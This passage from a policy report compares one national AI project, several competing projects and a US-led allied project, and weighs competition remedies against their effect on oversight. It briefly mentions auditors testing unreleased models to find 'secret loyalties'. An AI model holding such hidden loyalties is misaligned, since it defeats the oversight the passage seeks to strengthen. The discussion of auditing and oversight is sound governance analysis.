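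A single project would face fewer checks and balances. No Western competitor would have both the skill and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public, and it would probably work more closely with the president. To limit its power, its founders could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project was very powerful. With no competitors to take its customers, the project may lose nothing by ignoring a rule.

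One objection to having several projects is that each could release a dangerous model or have one stolen. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, five would have a combined chance of 9.6 percent. But a merger could change the risk per project. A merged project might be more careful because it had no rivals, or less careful because nobody outside could check its work.

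### An allied public-private project

Belfield proposes a compromise in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. He bases it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries share the costs and their level of access depends on what they pay. He ranks three kinds of project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Property | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied project |
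|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks the allied project first on five of the seven properties, based on his judgment rather than measurements. He expects it to be harder to misuse because several governments would have to agree. Chips could enforce this by blocking a large training run until every partner had approved it with a cryptographic key. Each partner would then have a veto that did not depend on trusting the others, though nobody has yet built such a system on the necessary scale.

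The proposal's main weakness is its feasibility. The F-35 programme became notorious for delays and rising costs, and AI changes much faster than fighter aircraft. Belfield also assumed that frontier training would soon be too expensive for almost everyone except the largest companies and states. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations makes this doubtful. Unless governments banned private training, developers outside the project would still produce strong models. If governments did ban it, Forethought's worry about a single Western project would apply again, though several governments would share control.

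A Forethought podcast discusses a more commercial version, modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Members would treat AGI as infrastructure and agree on shares and votes, which might make it easier to bring in allies without running the project as a weapons programme.

### Would the remedies weaken oversight?

Some remedies for concentration would make AI harder to oversee, and others could make it easier.

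| Remedy | Main benefit | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Helps researchers and newcomers | Positive if the operator checks large jobs |
| Merger review | Keeps developers independent | Small, with a few more companies to inspect |
| Open hosting | Gives newcomers access to powered sites | Depends on whether hosts can screen customers |
| Open-weight models | Cheap access for everyone | Negative for dangerous models |

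Governments could offer public computing to researchers and start-ups. Marciniak argues that universities need enough capacity to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. A 45 MW site would be enough for this and for training one strong model, and its operator would know who was using the chips. But public computing could strengthen the largest cloud companies if the government rents the capacity from them. Leach points to research showing that a US commission under Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt promoted public AI infrastructure as a way of "democratizing" research.

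Merger review would do little to weaken oversight, but it often comes too late. Korinek and Vipra want stronger powers to stop harmful deals in advance, because once a buyer has learned another company's secrets, an authority cannot undo that. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans large platforms from favouring their own services, but Korinek and Vipra note that its rules apply to a company only after it has met the Act's criteria for three years. That can be long enough for a new AI developer to catch up with the leaders or disappear.

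Under open hosting, the owners of large data centers would have to rent some capacity to any qualified customer on equal terms. A poorly written rule could force them to accept a customer who wanted to train a dangerous model in secret. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the rule to customers who prove their identity and report large training runs. Oversight might then improve, because a newcomer renting space in a known data center is easier to monitor than one that builds its own 45 MW site.

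Competition and safety conflict most sharply over open-weight models. These models make it cheap to compete with the leaders, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after releasing one cannot recall it. Forcing companies to publish their training methods carries a similar risk. Korinek and Vipra accept that competition may have to give way to safety if AI becomes dangerous enough.

Supervised access is a possible middle course. Auditors, and perhaps specialists from rival companies, could test unreleased models without taking copies. This would make secret loyalties easier to find while keeping the models away from criminals. Companies would probably resist letting rivals see their best work, so a regulator might have to choose the testers and limit what they could report to their employers.
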